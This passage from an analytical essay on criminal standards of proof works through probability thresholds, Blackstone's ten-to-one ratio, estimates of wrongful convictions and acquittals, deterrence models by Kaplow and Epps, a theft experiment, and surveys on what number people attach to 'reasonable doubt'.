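A fact-finder with a threshold of 10/11 convicts when these odds are above 10 to 1, which happens when

x > d/2 + (1/d) × ln[10(1 − g)/g].

With d = 2 and half the defendants guilty, the score has to be above 2.15 to convict. Of the innocent defendants, 1.6 percent score that high, but 56 percent of the guilty ones score lower and go free. The table gives the results for 1,000 defendants in each of five imaginary courts, all with the same 10/11 threshold.

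| d | Share guilty | Score needed to convict | Wrongful convictions | Wrongful acquittals | Wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 2.80 | 1.3 | 482 | 380 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.15 | 7.9 | 280 | 36 |
| 3 | 50% | 2.27 | 5.8 | 116 | 20 |
| 2 | 90% | 1.05 | 14.6 | 155 | 10.6 |
| 1 | 99% | −1.79 | 9.6 | 2.6 | 0.27 |

Only the court with d = 2 and 90 percent guilty comes close to Blackstone's ten, and that is a coincidence.

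When half the defendants are guilty, the fact-finder starts at even odds and needs evidence that favors guilt by more than ten to one. Poor evidence (d = 1) is almost never that strong, so the court convicts hardly anyone and nearly all its errors are wrongful acquittals. With better evidence, it convicts more of the guilty. When 99 percent of defendants are guilty, the fact-finder starts at odds of 99 to 1, already well past the threshold, and will acquit only if the evidence favors innocence by about ten to one. Poor evidence rarely does, so the court convicts 96 percent of innocent defendants. A judge who took the presumption of innocence seriously would not start at those odds, but would then no longer be convicting at a true probability of 10/11.

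A 10/11 threshold does fix the trade-off at the margin. Among defendants whose probability of guilt is exactly 10/11, ten are guilty for each one who is innocent, so lowering the threshold very slightly would convict ten more guilty people for each additional innocent one. But the ratio of guilty people freed to innocent people convicted counts every guilty person below the threshold and every innocent person above it, however far from it they are. If the fact-finder's probabilities are accurate, the threshold also guarantees that no more than one conviction in eleven is wrong. In the table, about 1 to 7 percent of convictions are wrong.

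A court could still insist on a ten-to-one ratio, but it would have to change its threshold whenever the mix of cases changed. With d = 2 and half the defendants guilty, it would have to lower the threshold to about 82 percent. With d = 1 and 99 percent guilty, it would have to raise it to about 97 percent. The first court would convict a defendant whose guilt was 90 percent probable, while the second would acquit the same defendant because of who else was on trial. If prosecutors dropped their weakest cases and the base rate of guilt rose, the court would have to demand more proof against the remaining defendants.

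The two courts would also make very different trades. Lowering the standard to 82 percent convicts about 6.5 more guilty people for each extra innocent person convicted. Raising it to 97 percent frees about 24 more guilty people for each innocent person spared conviction. Someone who thinks a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal should reject both changes. A fixed ratio also doesn't limit the number of errors, since a hundred wrongful convictions and a thousand wrongful acquittals satisfy Blackstone's ratio as well as one and ten do. DeKay concluded that the problem is the wish for a particular ratio, not the use of probability thresholds.

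### How often do courts convict the innocent?

The best estimate of how often innocent people are convicted concerns American death sentences. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote in 2006 that American criminal convictions had an error rate of 0.027 percent. He divided a figure for known exonerations, almost all of them in murder and rape cases, by the number of all felony convictions, including those for burglary and drug possession. *Rate of false conviction of criminal defendants who are sentenced to death* (Gross, O'Brien and colleagues, 2014) calls this "silly", because nobody looks for errors in most felony cases. About 95 percent of felony convictions come from plea bargains, and hardly anyone reviews them afterwards.

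Lawyers and courts do look for errors when a prisoner faces execution. Gross and colleagues followed the 7,482 people sentenced to death in American courts from 1973 to 2004. By the end of 2004, 117 of them, or 1.6 percent, had been exonerated. That figure underestimates the share who were innocent, because some prisoners had arrived on death row only recently, and courts had moved more than a third of the group to ordinary prison sentences, after which the search for mistakes mostly stopped. Prisoners no longer under threat of execution were exonerated at about one eighth the rate of those who still were.

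The researchers therefore used survival analysis, a method from medical statistics that accounts for patients who leave a study early. They counted each prisoner only for as long as he was under threat of execution, and estimated what share would have been exonerated if everyone had stayed under threat. The estimate after 21.4 years was 4.1 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 2.8 to 5.2 percent.

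The method assumes that the prisoners who left death row were as likely to be innocent as those who stayed, which is probably false. Courts may be more willing to reduce a sentence when they doubt the prisoner's guilt, and more careful as an execution approaches. When Gross and colleagues assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated and that resentenced prisoners were twice as likely as average to be exonerated, their estimate rose from 4.1 to 4.4 percent. If a tenth of the exonerated prisoners were guilty, the estimate would fall to 3.7 percent. They think 4.1 percent is conservative, since some innocent prisoners never manage to prove their innocence. They also warn against applying the estimate to other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue a murder on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary, and there are no data on how much difference this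 makes.

For ordinary trials, researchers have to estimate error without knowing who was guilty. *Estimating the Accuracy of Jury Verdicts* (Spencer 2006) used 290 felony trials from 2000 and 2001 in Los Angeles, Washington, the Bronx and Maricopa County, Arizona. The judge in each trial had said what verdict he or she would have given without a jury. Judge and jury agreed in 77 percent of the cases. In the other 23 percent, one of them must have been wrong, so the less accurate of the two was wrong in at least 11.5 percent of all the cases.

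The judge and jury could also agree and both be wrong. If each is right with probability p and they make their mistakes independently, they will agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which equals 77 percent when p is about 87 percent. But they hear the same witnesses, and a convincing liar may fool both. Spencer therefore treats 87 percent as an upper limit on the accuracy of these juries, on the plausible assumption that the judges were at least as accurate.

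To separate the two kinds of error, Spencer fitted a model that treated true guilt as a hidden variable and used the judge's and jurors' ratings of how strong the evidence was. He estimated that 72 percent of the defendants were guilty, and that juries convicted 25 percent of the innocent and acquitted 14 percent of the guilty, which would make about one conviction in ten wrong. In a later paper, *On Measuring the Balance between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals* (2007), he estimated 1.37 wrongful acquittals per wrongful conviction for juries, with a standard error of 0.75. For judges the ratio was only 0.13, because they would have convicted nearly all the guilty and many more of the innocent than juries did.

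These figures are far from ten, but they are fragile. The four courts were not a random sample. The model also ignores strong but misleading evidence that sways both judge and jury, and it may classify a guilty defendant as innocent if both thought the case against him was weak. Other versions of the model, which Spencer rejected as unsatisfactory, produced estimates ranging from 6 to 69 percent for the share of innocent defendants convicted.

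A low ratio also does not by itself show that juries use a low threshold, as the imaginary courts illustrate. Inferring the threshold also requires the two error rates and the base rate. In the bell-curve model, Spencer's estimates correspond to a d of about 1.75 and a conviction threshold of roughly 64 percent. That would be very low for "beyond a reasonable doubt", but the estimates are too rough to establish that juries use it.

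Newer data show more about why wrongful convictions happen than about how often they do. A 2026 review, *Comparative perspectives on wrongful convictions*, reports that 65 percent of the exonerations in a US national registry involved perjury or false accusation, and 62 percent involved official misconduct. Most involved several causes. In such cases the evidence may look strong to an honest jury, so a higher standard of proof would not necessarily have prevented the conviction.

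### Why wrongful acquittals are harder to count

An innocent prisoner has a reason to keep looking for new evidence, and sometimes a lawyer to help, while a guilty person who has been acquitted has good reason to keep quiet. The American rule against double jeopardy also prevents the state from trying him again, so the police have little reason to keep investigating. Even exonerations through DNA take an average of 14 years, according to *Reducing Error in the Criminal Justice System* (Findley, 2018), and nobody makes a comparable effort to prove that a jury was wrong to acquit.

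People also disagree about which acquittals to count as errors. A jury may acquit a man it believes guilty because the prosecution failed to prove it, because it pities him or because it thinks the law is unjust. Findley doubts that such verdicts are errors at all, since American juries exist partly to restrain the government. But the man may still be dangerous, whatever the jury's reasons, so any measure of the harm from crime has to include him.

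The philosopher Larry Laudan has nevertheless tried to estimate the number. One of his main sources is Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel's study of more than 3,500 American jury trials in the 1950s, which also asked judges for their own verdicts. In about 17 percent of the trials, the jury acquitted and the judge would have convicted. The judges described only about 15 percent of the acquittals as clear, and Laudan treated the other acquitted defendants as probably guilty. After adding cases that prosecutors dropped, he concluded that the system fails to convict 38 to 40 percent of guilty defendants.

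Findley thinks this is little better than a guess. Judges were also convinced of the guilt of many prisoners whom DNA later cleared, so a judge's disagreement with a jury doesn't show which was right. By definition, the evidence in a close case leaves room for doubt. Dei Vecchi adds in *Laudan's Error. Reasonable Doubt and Acquittals of Guilty People* that even if Laudan's total were correct, it would not show that the standard of proof was responsible. Laudan himself complains that "reasonable doubt" is too vague and subjective to set any definite threshold, which makes it hard for him to blame the threshold for being too high.

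### Laudan's comparison of risks

Laudan's more basic argument, that the error ratio is the wrong thing to look at, doesn't depend on his uncertain numbers. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan (2008) proposes comparing the risk that a court will wrongly convict an innocent citizen of a serious crime with the risk that someone a court wrongly acquitted will commit one against her. A justice system protects her badly if it makes the first risk tiny by making the second large.

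Findley describes how Laudan later put numbers on the harms. Laudan estimates that a violent offender who goes free will commit 1.2 further violent crimes on average, so he counts a wrongful acquittal as 1.2 harms. He counts a wrongful conviction as 2.2, which is one harm to the innocent prisoner plus 1.2 crimes by the real offender, who is still at large. The ratio is a little under two to one, which gives a threshold of 2.2/(2.2 + 1.2), or 65 percent.

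The imaginary court with d = 2 and half its defendants guilty shows why this might matter. At the 10/11 threshold, it makes 8 wrongful convictions and 280 wrongful acquittals, which cause 353 units of harm on Laudan's scale. At 65 percent, it makes 48 wrongful convictions and 121 wrongful acquittals, and the harm falls to 252. The court convicts 159 more guilty people and 40 more innocent ones at the lower threshold. Anyone who rejects that threshold has to explain why those 40 people matter more than the larger number of victims it would spare.

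The result depends heavily on the estimate of reoffending. If each wrongful acquittal led to seven violent crimes, the figure Teichman attributes to Laudan, the threshold would be 53 percent. Laudan also treats years in prison and an average violent crime as equal harms, although some violent crimes are far less serious than a long sentence and others far worse. By Findley's account, Laudan wants courts to bring the ratio of wrongful acquittals to wrongful convictions closer to two to one. This repeats the mistake DeKay identified, because a ratio of harms can be used to set a threshold but not to predict how many errors of each kind will occur.

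Laudan's proposal is more modest than a 65 percent standard for everyone. He would keep proof beyond a reasonable doubt for first-time defendants and use clear and convincing evidence for those with previous convictions, who are more likely to offend again. Findley replies that even accurate figures for harm would not justify this, because the state itself inflicts the harm when it imprisons an innocent person, whereas after a wrongful acquittal another person chooses to commit the next crime. He compares the government to a doctor, who has a duty to care for patients but whose first duty is not to injure them. He would rather improve the evidence, which can reduce both kinds of error.

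Paul Cassell, another law professor, is not persuaded by the distinction between harms the state inflicts and harms it fails to prevent. According to Findley, Cassell thinks modern governments also have a special responsibility to protect people from crime. But Cassell (2018), in *Tradeoffs Between Wrongful Convictions and Wrongful Acquittals*, rejects Laudan's proposal too, because it is unconstitutional under existing Supreme Court decisions and because he does not think Laudan has found a convincing way to weigh the two errors against each other.

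Cassell suggests a way to get most of the benefit lawfully. Courts could place violent offenders on long periods of parole, on condition that they commit no new crimes. If police arrested one of them again, the state could treat the new offence as a parole violation, which it may prove to a lower standard. This might satisfy the Constitution, but the moral question largely remains, because an innocent parolee would still face prison on weaker evidence than other people would.

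I think Findley is right that the numbers can't support a reform this drastic, but his doctor analogy leaves something out.

### When the event is rare

Laudan's plan treats a person's record as a guide to future violence. Many American courts similarly use statistical tools before trial to flag defendants who might commit a violent offence if released. Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, calculates how good such a tool would have to be for its flags to be right at least half the time.

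In most places, police arrest 2 to 5 percent of released defendants for a violent felony before their trial. At a base rate of 3 percent, the odds against a violent arrest are 97 to 3. A flag needs a likelihood ratio of about 32 to raise the probability of arrest to 50 percent, meaning it is 32 times as common among people who will be arrested as among the rest. Reaching 75 percent, a common translation of clear and convincing evidence, would require a likelihood ratio of 97, and a 10/11 threshold would require 323. Pollanen finds that existing tools have likelihood ratios between 2 and 6.

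COMPAS, a widely studied commercial tool, flagged 39.6 percent of the people in a Florida dataset who were later arrested for violence and 9.2 percent of those who were not, a likelihood ratio of 4.3. If 30 of 1,000 defendants would be arrested for violence, a base rate of 3 percent, it would flag about 12 of them and 89 of the other 970, so only about 12 percent of its flags would be right.

Evidence of the same strength can be enough in a criminal trial. If 72 percent of defendants are guilty, as Spencer estimated, a likelihood ratio of 4.3 raises the probability of guilt to almost 92 percent, just above a 10/11 threshold. By the time of a trial, the police have usually narrowed a large population down to one suspect, and that narrowing supplies most of the proof. A tool that screens everyone starts without it, so it needs much stronger evidence to reach the same threshold.

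Rescaling the scores does not help, because the same people stay above the threshold. A better objection is that judges already detain the defendants who look most dangerous, so figures for those they release may understate the base rate. Pollanen replies that even doubling the rate to 6 percent would leave the required likelihood ratio at about 16. Heavy policing may make flags less accurate for some groups, because people who will never commit a violent offence pick up arrests and other recorded risk factors. In one of his invented examples, two groups have the same 3 percent base rate, but 64 percent of flags are correct in the lightly policed group and only 11 percent in the heavily policed one.

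In *Addington*, the justices worried that psychiatrists might never be able to prove dangerousness beyond a reasonable doubt. For rare violence, these tools don't meet even the preponderance standard. Detention could still be justified if the crime were terrible enough to warrant acting on a small probability. But a court that detains people on flags that are right 12 percent of the time holds eight or nine people to prevent one violent offence. Under the formula, this is justified only if missing such an offence is at least 7.5 times as bad as detaining someone needlessly.

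## What happens when people outside the courtroom respond to the bar?

The calculations so far assume that the same people come to trial whatever the standard of proof. But changing the standard may affect how many people break the law, whom prosecutors charge and what sentences legislators set. In *The Elementary Epistemic Arithmetic of Criminal Justice*, Laudan counted the danger from people whom courts wrongly acquit. Nearly two centuries earlier, the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had also counted the crimes of others who "would be encouraged by the example of his impunity" (quoted in Kaplow's *Burden of Proof*, 2012).

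### Deterrence and chilling

Kaplow, who teaches law and economics at Harvard, thinks the law should set the bar based on how it affects people's behavior before anyone goes to court. A lower bar makes punishment more likely for people who do harm, so it deters some of them. It also makes punishment more likely for people whose harmless conduct looks harmful, so some of them give up that conduct, which Kaplow calls chilling. A company may avoid cutting its prices because a court could mistake competition for an attempt to destroy a rival. A doctor may turn away a high-risk patient for fear of a malpractice suit.

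The formal model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) has two groups of people. Members of one group can commit an act that benefits them and does harm h to others, while members of the other can commit a benign act that benefits them and harms nobody. Officials check a fraction of all these acts and bring the people responsible before a tribunal, which imposes a fine if the evidence is stronger than a fixed bar. People know how much they would gain from the act, and they go ahead if the gain is larger than the expected sanction, which is the chance of a check, times the chance that the tribunal finds against them, times the fine.

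Suppose lowering the bar a little raises the expected sanction for the harmful act from 100 to 110. The change deters people who would have gained between 100 and 110 from the act. If each act does 300 of harm, society gains about 195 from each one deterred, which is the harm avoided minus the roughly 105 the person would have gained. Suppose the same change raises the expected sanction for the benign act from 10 to 12. Each person who gives up that act loses about 11. The change is worthwhile if it chills fewer than about 18 benign acts for each harmful act it deters.

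Lowering the bar becomes less worthwhile as expected sanctions rise. If expected sanctions started at 275 for the harmful act and 60 for the benign one, deterring a harmful act would gain only about 20, while chilling a benign act would lose about 61. To produce a net gain, lowering the bar would then have to deter more than three harmful acts for each benign act it chilled.

At the best bar, the total gain from deterring slightly more harm equals the total loss from chilling slightly more benign conduct. In symbols, let b_H and b_B be the expected sanctions for the harmful and benign acts. People who would gain exactly that much are on the brink of giving up the act, and f_H and f_B measure how many of them there are. Let g_H and g_B measure how often each kind of act produces evidence exactly at the bar. Lowering the bar slightly deters people in proportion to g_H × f_H and chills people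 in proportion to g_B × f_B. The condition for the best bar is therefore

g_H × f_H × (h − b_H) = g_B × f_B × b_B.

If the left side is larger, the bar should come down. If the right side is larger, it should go up.

### Why the best bar may be far from 50 percent

Kaplow's bar is a strength of evidence, not a probability of guilt, but we can work out the probability that goes with it. Let n_H and n_B be the numbers of people who still commit each kind of act. If officials check the same fraction of both, the odds that a defendant whose evidence is exactly at the bar did harm are (n_H × g_H)/(n_B × g_B). Combining this with the condition above gives the odds at the best bar:

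[(f_B/n_B) × b_B] / [(f_H/n_H) × (h − b_H)].

This looks like the decision-theoretic threshold, but here the stakes depend on other people's future conduct. f_H/n_H is the share of people still doing harm who would stop if the expected sanction rose by one unit, and f_B/n_B is the corresponding share for people doing benign acts.

Suppose that at the best bar h is 300, b_H is 100 and b_B is 10. If one more unit of expected sanction would deter 1 percent of harmful acts and 1 percent of benign ones, the odds of harm at the bar are 10 to 200, so the tribunal should punish a defendant who is about 5 percent likely to have done harm. If one more unit would deter 1 percent of benign acts but only 0.01 percent of harmful ones, the odds are 5 to 1, a probability of 83 percent. A 50 percent threshold would be right only by coincidence, and Kaplow shows that the best bar can correspond to any probability.

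His condition does not include the share of defendants who are guilty, and he uses an example to show why that share is a poor measure of success. If a law works so well that nobody breaks it, but the court enforcing it makes a rare mistake, everyone the court punishes is innocent. If everybody breaks the law and the court punishes people at random, everyone it punishes is guilty, even though the law has failed completely.

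This is a persuasive objection to judging a court by its error ratio. It does not follow that courts should punish people who are probably innocent. In the basic model the sanction is a payment, and the money goes to somebody else. Fining an innocent person therefore costs society nothing unless the risk of it changes what people do. Harlan and Brennan were concerned first with what a wrongful conviction does to the person convicted, and Ross's rule would forbid a court to blame someone it believed was 95 percent likely to be innocent. The model fits a dispute about pollution or pricing better than a murder trial. (It also fits badly where the decision is whether to allow future conduct, such as selling a new drug. Kaplow treats those cases separately.)

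Kaplow admits that most of the quantities are hard to measure, but replies that a court applying the ordinary civil standard needs nearly the same information, because the base rate depends on how many people the bar has deterred and chilled. The only extra item is the amount of harm, which courts already estimate when they award damages. His reply seems right for a legislature designing a rule from scratch. A judge with one case to decide has an easier task, since she can estimate the base rate from the cases that arrive.

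### How a stricter bar can punish more innocent people

A stricter bar protects each innocent defendant, but it may also bring more innocent people to court. Suppose 1,000 surgeons are considering a risky but proper operation. Under a lax bar, a surgeon who operates has a 10 percent chance of being wrongly found negligent. Only 200 go ahead, and courts make 20 mistaken findings. Under a stricter bar, the risk falls to 4 percent, 900 surgeons operate, and courts make 36 mistaken findings. Most people would still prefer the stricter bar, because 700 more patients get the operation.

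For small changes, mistaken sanctions increase when the number of people acting grows by a larger percentage than the risk to each person falls. In the symbols above, this happens when b_B × f_B is larger than n_B.

Because of the extra benign acts, raising the bar can even lower the probability that a defendant at the bar did harm. Suppose 100 harmful and 100 benign acts reach the court, and evidence that just meets the bar is twice as likely to come from a harmful act as from a benign one. A defendant facing that evidence is 67 percent likely to have done harm. The court then raises the bar until evidence that just meets it is three times as likely to come from a harmful act. If 120 harmful and 400 benign acts now reach the court, the odds that a defendant at the new bar did harm are 360 to 400, a probability of 47 percent.

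Crimes such as murder and car theft work differently. The police usually start from a crime and look for whoever did it, so innocent people come under suspicion only when somebody else has committed one. If a stricter bar weakens deterrence, there will be more crimes to investigate and more chances to accuse the wrong person. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 burglary investigations end in a wrongful conviction. If a stricter bar cuts that to 1.5 percent but more burglaries raise the number of investigations to 1,600, wrongful convictions rise from 20 to 24.

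In the invented court with d = 2 and half its defendants guilty, raising the threshold from 65 percent to 10/11 cut wrongful convictions from 48 to 8, so the number of innocent people on trial would have to increase sixfold to cancel the gain. Deterred surgeons might return in such numbers if nearly all of them had been only narrowly deterred, but it is hard to believe that a jury instruction would increase serious crimes such as burglary that much. The effect of a small change to an already high bar would be easier to cancel.

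### Epps's case against the Blackstone principle

Kaplow mostly considers people deciding whether to break a rule. Epps (2015), in *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice*, added prosecutors, legislators and voters, and argued that their responses could leave innocent defendants no better off. He was criticizing what he called the Blackstone principle, the preference for avoiding wrongful convictions even if that means more errors overall. He thought its appeal came from imagining one case with a terrible penalty. In Blackstone's time death was the only penalty for many crimes, whereas a modern state can choose between punishing a few people harshly and many people leniently.

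If courts convict fewer of the guilty, legislators can restore deterrence by lengthening sentences. Innocent people whom courts still convict then serve longer. Legislators may also define crimes more broadly or weaken other protections for defendants. If crime increases, the police will arrest more people, so the number of wrongful convictions could rise even if the rate falls.

Epps also thought the principle changed how the public understands a verdict. People who believe that courts almost never convict the innocent will treat former prisoners worse, and people who believe that many guilty people go free will be more suspicious of someone a jury has acquitted. Voters who cannot imagine being convicted by mistake have little reason to care how the system treats defendants. Epps suggested that if the risk of error were more widely acknowledged, voters might be more sympathetic and punishment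 might be milder.

His point about sentences is weaker than it first appears, because in Kaplow's model the same combination of a stricter bar and heavier penalties helps the innocent. A stricter bar removes the weakest cases, in which innocent people are most common. If the penalty then rises just enough to keep the expected sanction for guilty people the same, the expected sanction for innocent people falls. In the invented court, raising the bar from 65 percent to 10/11 reduces convictions of the guilty from 379 to 220, so a ten-year sentence would have to rise to about 17 years. Innocent prisoners would then serve about 140 years in total instead of 480.

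Longer sentences could still leave the innocent worse off if legislators went far beyond restoring deterrence, as they might if voters were angry about acquittals. (Kaplow's result has an awkward implication of its own. Taken to the limit, it recommends enormous penalties and almost impossible standards of proof for every offence, including littering, and he acknowledges that real legal systems do nothing of the kind.)

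### The replies, and Epps's answer

Bronsteen and Masur (2015), in *The Overlooked Benefits of the Blackstone Principle*, accepted that responses outside the courtroom matter but argued that Epps had listed mainly the bad ones. If legislators respond with longer sentences and broader statutes, those measures prevent some crime, so it is unclear whether crime rises at all. A heavier stigma gives would-be offenders another reason to obey the law. A high standard of proof also keeps prosecutors from charging some innocent people, which spares them an ordeal that an acquittal does not fully undo.

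Bronsteen and Masur's most concrete argument comes from research on happiness. Prisoners adapt to prison, so the tenth year is not nearly as bad as the first. After release, former prisoners have trouble with their families, jobs and health, and these problems are almost as severe after one year inside as after ten or twenty. An innocent person therefore gains far more from avoiding prison altogether than from having a twenty-year sentence halved. This greatly weakens the claim that longer sentences cancel the benefit of fewer wrongful convictions. Bronsteen and Masur acknowledge that it does not answer Epps's point about a rising number of convictions.

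In *Benefits of Error in Criminal Justice*, Joel Johnson argued that the Blackstone principle also promotes equality. As Epps (2016) reports in *One Last Word on the Blackstone Principle*, Johnson expected prosecutors to bring more borderline cases if the principle disappeared. Public defenders already have more work than they can handle, so their clients would get worse representation, while rich defendants could still pay for good lawyers. Johnson also thought that many of the political pressures Epps described would exist whichever error courts preferred.

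Epps replied that prosecutors may already avoid winnable cases against people with excellent lawyers, which would effectively exempt the rich from prosecution. A lower standard might expose them to it, but would also lead to more charges against poor people, and he conceded that nobody knows which effect would be larger. There is little direct evidence about which cases prosecutors choose not to bring. Kozinski (2015), writing as a judge in *Criminal Law 2.0*, observed that very few defendants go free after trial, and asked whether the heavy burden of proof deters prosecutors from charging many guilty people. If so, counting acquittals misses some of the guilty people who escape conviction because of the standard.

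A third critic, Laura Appleman, objected that criminal cases set the state against an individual who may lose his liberty or his life, and that weaker protections would burden people who are already marginalised. Epps answered that severe penalties make wrongful acquittals more serious too, and that he had discussed the state's special role at length. He agreed that unequal treatment of the disadvantaged is the central problem in criminal justice, but doubted that courts could solve it, because elected politicians choose the judges.

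Epps also defended two of his original points. He argued that Johnson had ignored the possibility that more crime would mean more wrongful convictions. He also argued that Bronsteen and Masur had relied on studies of former prisoners in a society that believes it rarely convicts the innocent, and that the stigma might be milder in a society without that belief. They had anticipated this objection and replied that the habits that help people survive in prison make ordinary life harder regardless of stigma. But Epps called most of this "quibbling". He accepted that his analysis had been one-sided and that he had not shown that the principle harms innocent defendants, and he thought it would be premature to change the law. He maintained only that a belief about which error is worse in a single case cannot establish which rule is best for the whole system.

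That narrower conclusion is sound, and Kaplow's model supports it. But Epps's theory justifies lowering the criminal standard only if several responses are large and push in the same direction, and he offered no measurements of them.

### An experiment with theft

Economists have a standard argument that both kinds of error weaken deterrence equally. A wrongful acquittal makes crime more attractive, and a wrongful conviction makes honesty less attractive. Suppose a thief gains g and faces a fine of f, the court acquits guilty people with probability a, and it convicts innocent people with probability c. The thief expects to gain g − (1 − a) × f, while an honest person expects to lose c × f. Honesty pays better if

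(1 − a − c) × f > g.

Adding a percentage point to either error rate reduces deterrence by the same amount. If deterrence were the only concern, the best bar would minimize the sum of the two rates, a + c, and would usually be much lower than proof beyond a reasonable doubt. In the invented court with d = 2, that bar would convict 84 percent of the guilty and 16 percent of the innocent.

In *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (2012), Rizzolli and Stanca tested whether wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals weaken deterrence equally. They suspected that wrongful convictions weaken it more, because people dislike risk, feel losses more strongly than gains, or resent a rule that punishes them for obeying it. In their experiment, students at the University of Milan–Bicocca decided whether to steal €10 from another student, knowing their exact chances of being fined €10 if they stole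 and if they did not.

In the first study, each of 48 students faced every condition. The share who stole was 29 percent when the court made no errors, 81 percent when it let half of the thieves off, 87 percent when it fined half of the honest students, and 77 percent when both error rates were 25 percent. In the second study, 144 students each made one decision, with 36 students in each condition.

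| Court's error | Starting money | Final money if honest | Final money if a thief | Share who stole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frees half of thieves | €10 | €10 | €10 or €20 | 75.0% |
| Fines half of honest students | €10 | €0 or €10 | €10 | 91.7% |
| Frees half of thieves | €0 | €0 | €0 or €10 | 94.4% |
| Fines half of honest students | €20 | €10 or €20 | €20 | 77.8% |

Among students who started with €10, wrongful fines led to more theft than wrongful acquittals did, a statistically significant difference of six students out of 36. But the last two rows show that the type of error was not the cause. When the possible outcomes were €0 and €10, more than 90 percent stole, whichever error the court made. When they were €10 and €20, about three quarters did. Students seem to value €10 more when they would otherwise have nothing than when they are already sure of €10. Once Rizzolli and Stanca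 held the value of the gain constant, they found no significant difference between the two errors.

Among students with the same amount of money, wrongful convictions still weakened deterrence more than wrongful acquittals did, because they left honest students poorer than when they started. Rizzolli and Stanca see this as an economic reason for courts to favor defendants, but it is a modest one. The error rates were very high, and in every condition with errors, stealing offered at least as good a range of outcomes as honesty. The experiment therefore shows that people notice both kinds of error, but not how they would respond if a court's error rate rose from 2 percent to 3.

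The game also assumes that an innocent person can avoid the risk of a wrongful fine by stealing, since a thief faces a different risk instead. The economist Henrik Lando has pointed out that many real mistakes are about identity. A man whom the police might wrongly accuse of his neighbour's burglary runs that risk whether or not he commits a burglary himself, so the risk gives him no reason to commit one. The game also didn't include a harmless act that looks like theft, so it tested deterrence but not chilling.

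### Who has to know about the bar?

Deterrence and chilling both require people to have some idea, before they act, of how likely a court is to punish them. The students knew because the experimenters told them. Few burglars could explain how judges define reasonable doubt, though they may notice how often their friends avoid punishment. Hospitals and large companies have lawyers, so a lower bar might chill careful organisations more than it deters reckless individuals. A stricter bar can increase the number of innocent people punished only if enough surgeons or burglars change their behaviour in response.

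Prosecutors also have to look ahead, because they decide whom to charge by predicting what a jury will do. Litigants have to look ahead too when they choose which evidence to collect. Legislators can react to last year's crime figures without knowing that the standard of proof affected them. Voters' sympathy for defendants depends on how often they believe courts convict the innocent, even if that belief is wrong.

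Some effects of the bar do not depend on anyone's expectations. A prisoner cannot rob people outside prison, and a robber whom a jury wrongly acquits may rob again without having thought about the standard of proof. Laudan's estimate of the harm from wrongful acquittals is based on these later crimes, so it does not assume that anyone outside the courtroom responds to the bar.

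## Do fact-finders apply the standard they are given?

A stricter standard of proof can embolden surgeons or burglars only if fact-finders find against defendants less often under it. In most trials, jurors hear the standard as a phrase without a number, and each has to decide what it means. Researchers have asked people to put a number on the phrase, changed the wording in mock trials, and studied what happened when the law changed. The results suggest that the phrase has some influence on verdicts, but much less than a threshold in a formula would.

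### What number do people have in mind?

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) describes a Washington robbery case, *In re As.H.* (2004), in which a court found a boy guilty on the victim's identification alone. She had picked him out of a set of photographs about a month after three young men robbed her, and put her certainty at seven or eight out of ten. An appeals court reversed the finding by two votes to one. The majority relied partly on a survey showing that few judges would accept an 80 percent probability as proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The dissenting judge called the attempt to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

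Rita Simon and Linda Mahan published the survey in 1971 in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*. Others repeated it with new groups of judges, and the averages hardly changed in forty years.

| Who answered | Preponderance | Beyond a reasonable doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 400 judges (Simon and Mahan) | 61% | 89% |
| 69 jurors in one Illinois county (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | 79% |
| 88 sociology students (Simon and Mahan) | 73% | 89% |
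| 195 federal judges (McCauliff, 1982) | 56% | 90% |
| 124 trial judges, 2007 to 2012 | 54% | 90% |

The judges' average for reasonable doubt is very close to the 91 percent that Kaplan's formula gives for Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. But individual judges disagreed considerably. About a third of Simon and Mahan's judges said 100 percent, a third said 90 or 95, and a third said 80.

The jurors' answers are more worrying, because they placed the criminal standard only six points above the civil one, while the judges in the same study placed it 28 points above. Only 69 jurors took part, but later studies of ordinary people also found low or scattered answers. In an experiment with 480 adults from the community, Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick got an average of 61 percent for reasonable doubt. Harry Saunders taught 130 business professionals some probability before asking them, and their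 answers still ran from 50 to 99.9 percent.

Differences of this size would matter a great deal if people acted on them. In the invented court with d = 2, where half of the 1,000 defendants are guilty, lowering the threshold from 90 to 61 percent would raise wrongful convictions from 9 to 55 and cut wrongful acquittals from 270 to 109.

But people may not act on the numbers they give, so Simon estimated their threshold without asking for it. She played a recorded trial to a group of people, then asked half of them for a verdict and the other half for the probability that the defendant did it. Suppose 30 percent of the first half convict, and 30 percent of the second half put the probability above 75 percent. If the two halves are alike, and people convict whenever guilt seems probable enough, their threshold is about 75 percent.

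In *Modeling the Impact of Extralegal Bias and Defined Standards of Proof*, MacCoun (1984) used 321 mock jurors in a car theft case to compare several ways of estimating how much proof people require to convict. The indirect methods, including a ranking method, predicted verdicts better than asking people directly. He suspected that the direct answers were too high because people wanted to sound responsible. If so, the surveys overstate the threshold.

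Indirect methods also show that jurors' thresholds vary with factors that judges' instructions don't mention. MacCoun describes two experiments by the psychologist Norbert Kerr, who estimated each mock juror's threshold from the juror's verdict and confidence in it. Jurors required less evidence when the victim was attractive and had taken precautions against the crime. They required more when the prescribed penalty was heavier, a result Ross would approve of. The judges in Simon and Mahan's survey, by contrast, kept to the official view that one standard covers every crime, and gave almost the same figure for 14 offences.

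### Jurors who disagree with Blackstone

Before Christopher Sanchez's trial in Texas for assaulting a public servant, his lawyer asked 61 prospective jurors whether they agreed with Blackstone's maxim. Forty-nine disagreed, five agreed and seven were undecided. The appeals court noted that some might have objected to the number ten, or to the idea that any error is acceptable. Brandon Garrett and Gregory Mitchell open *Error Aversions and Due Process* with this case, and their surveys suggest that the prospective jurors were fairly typical.

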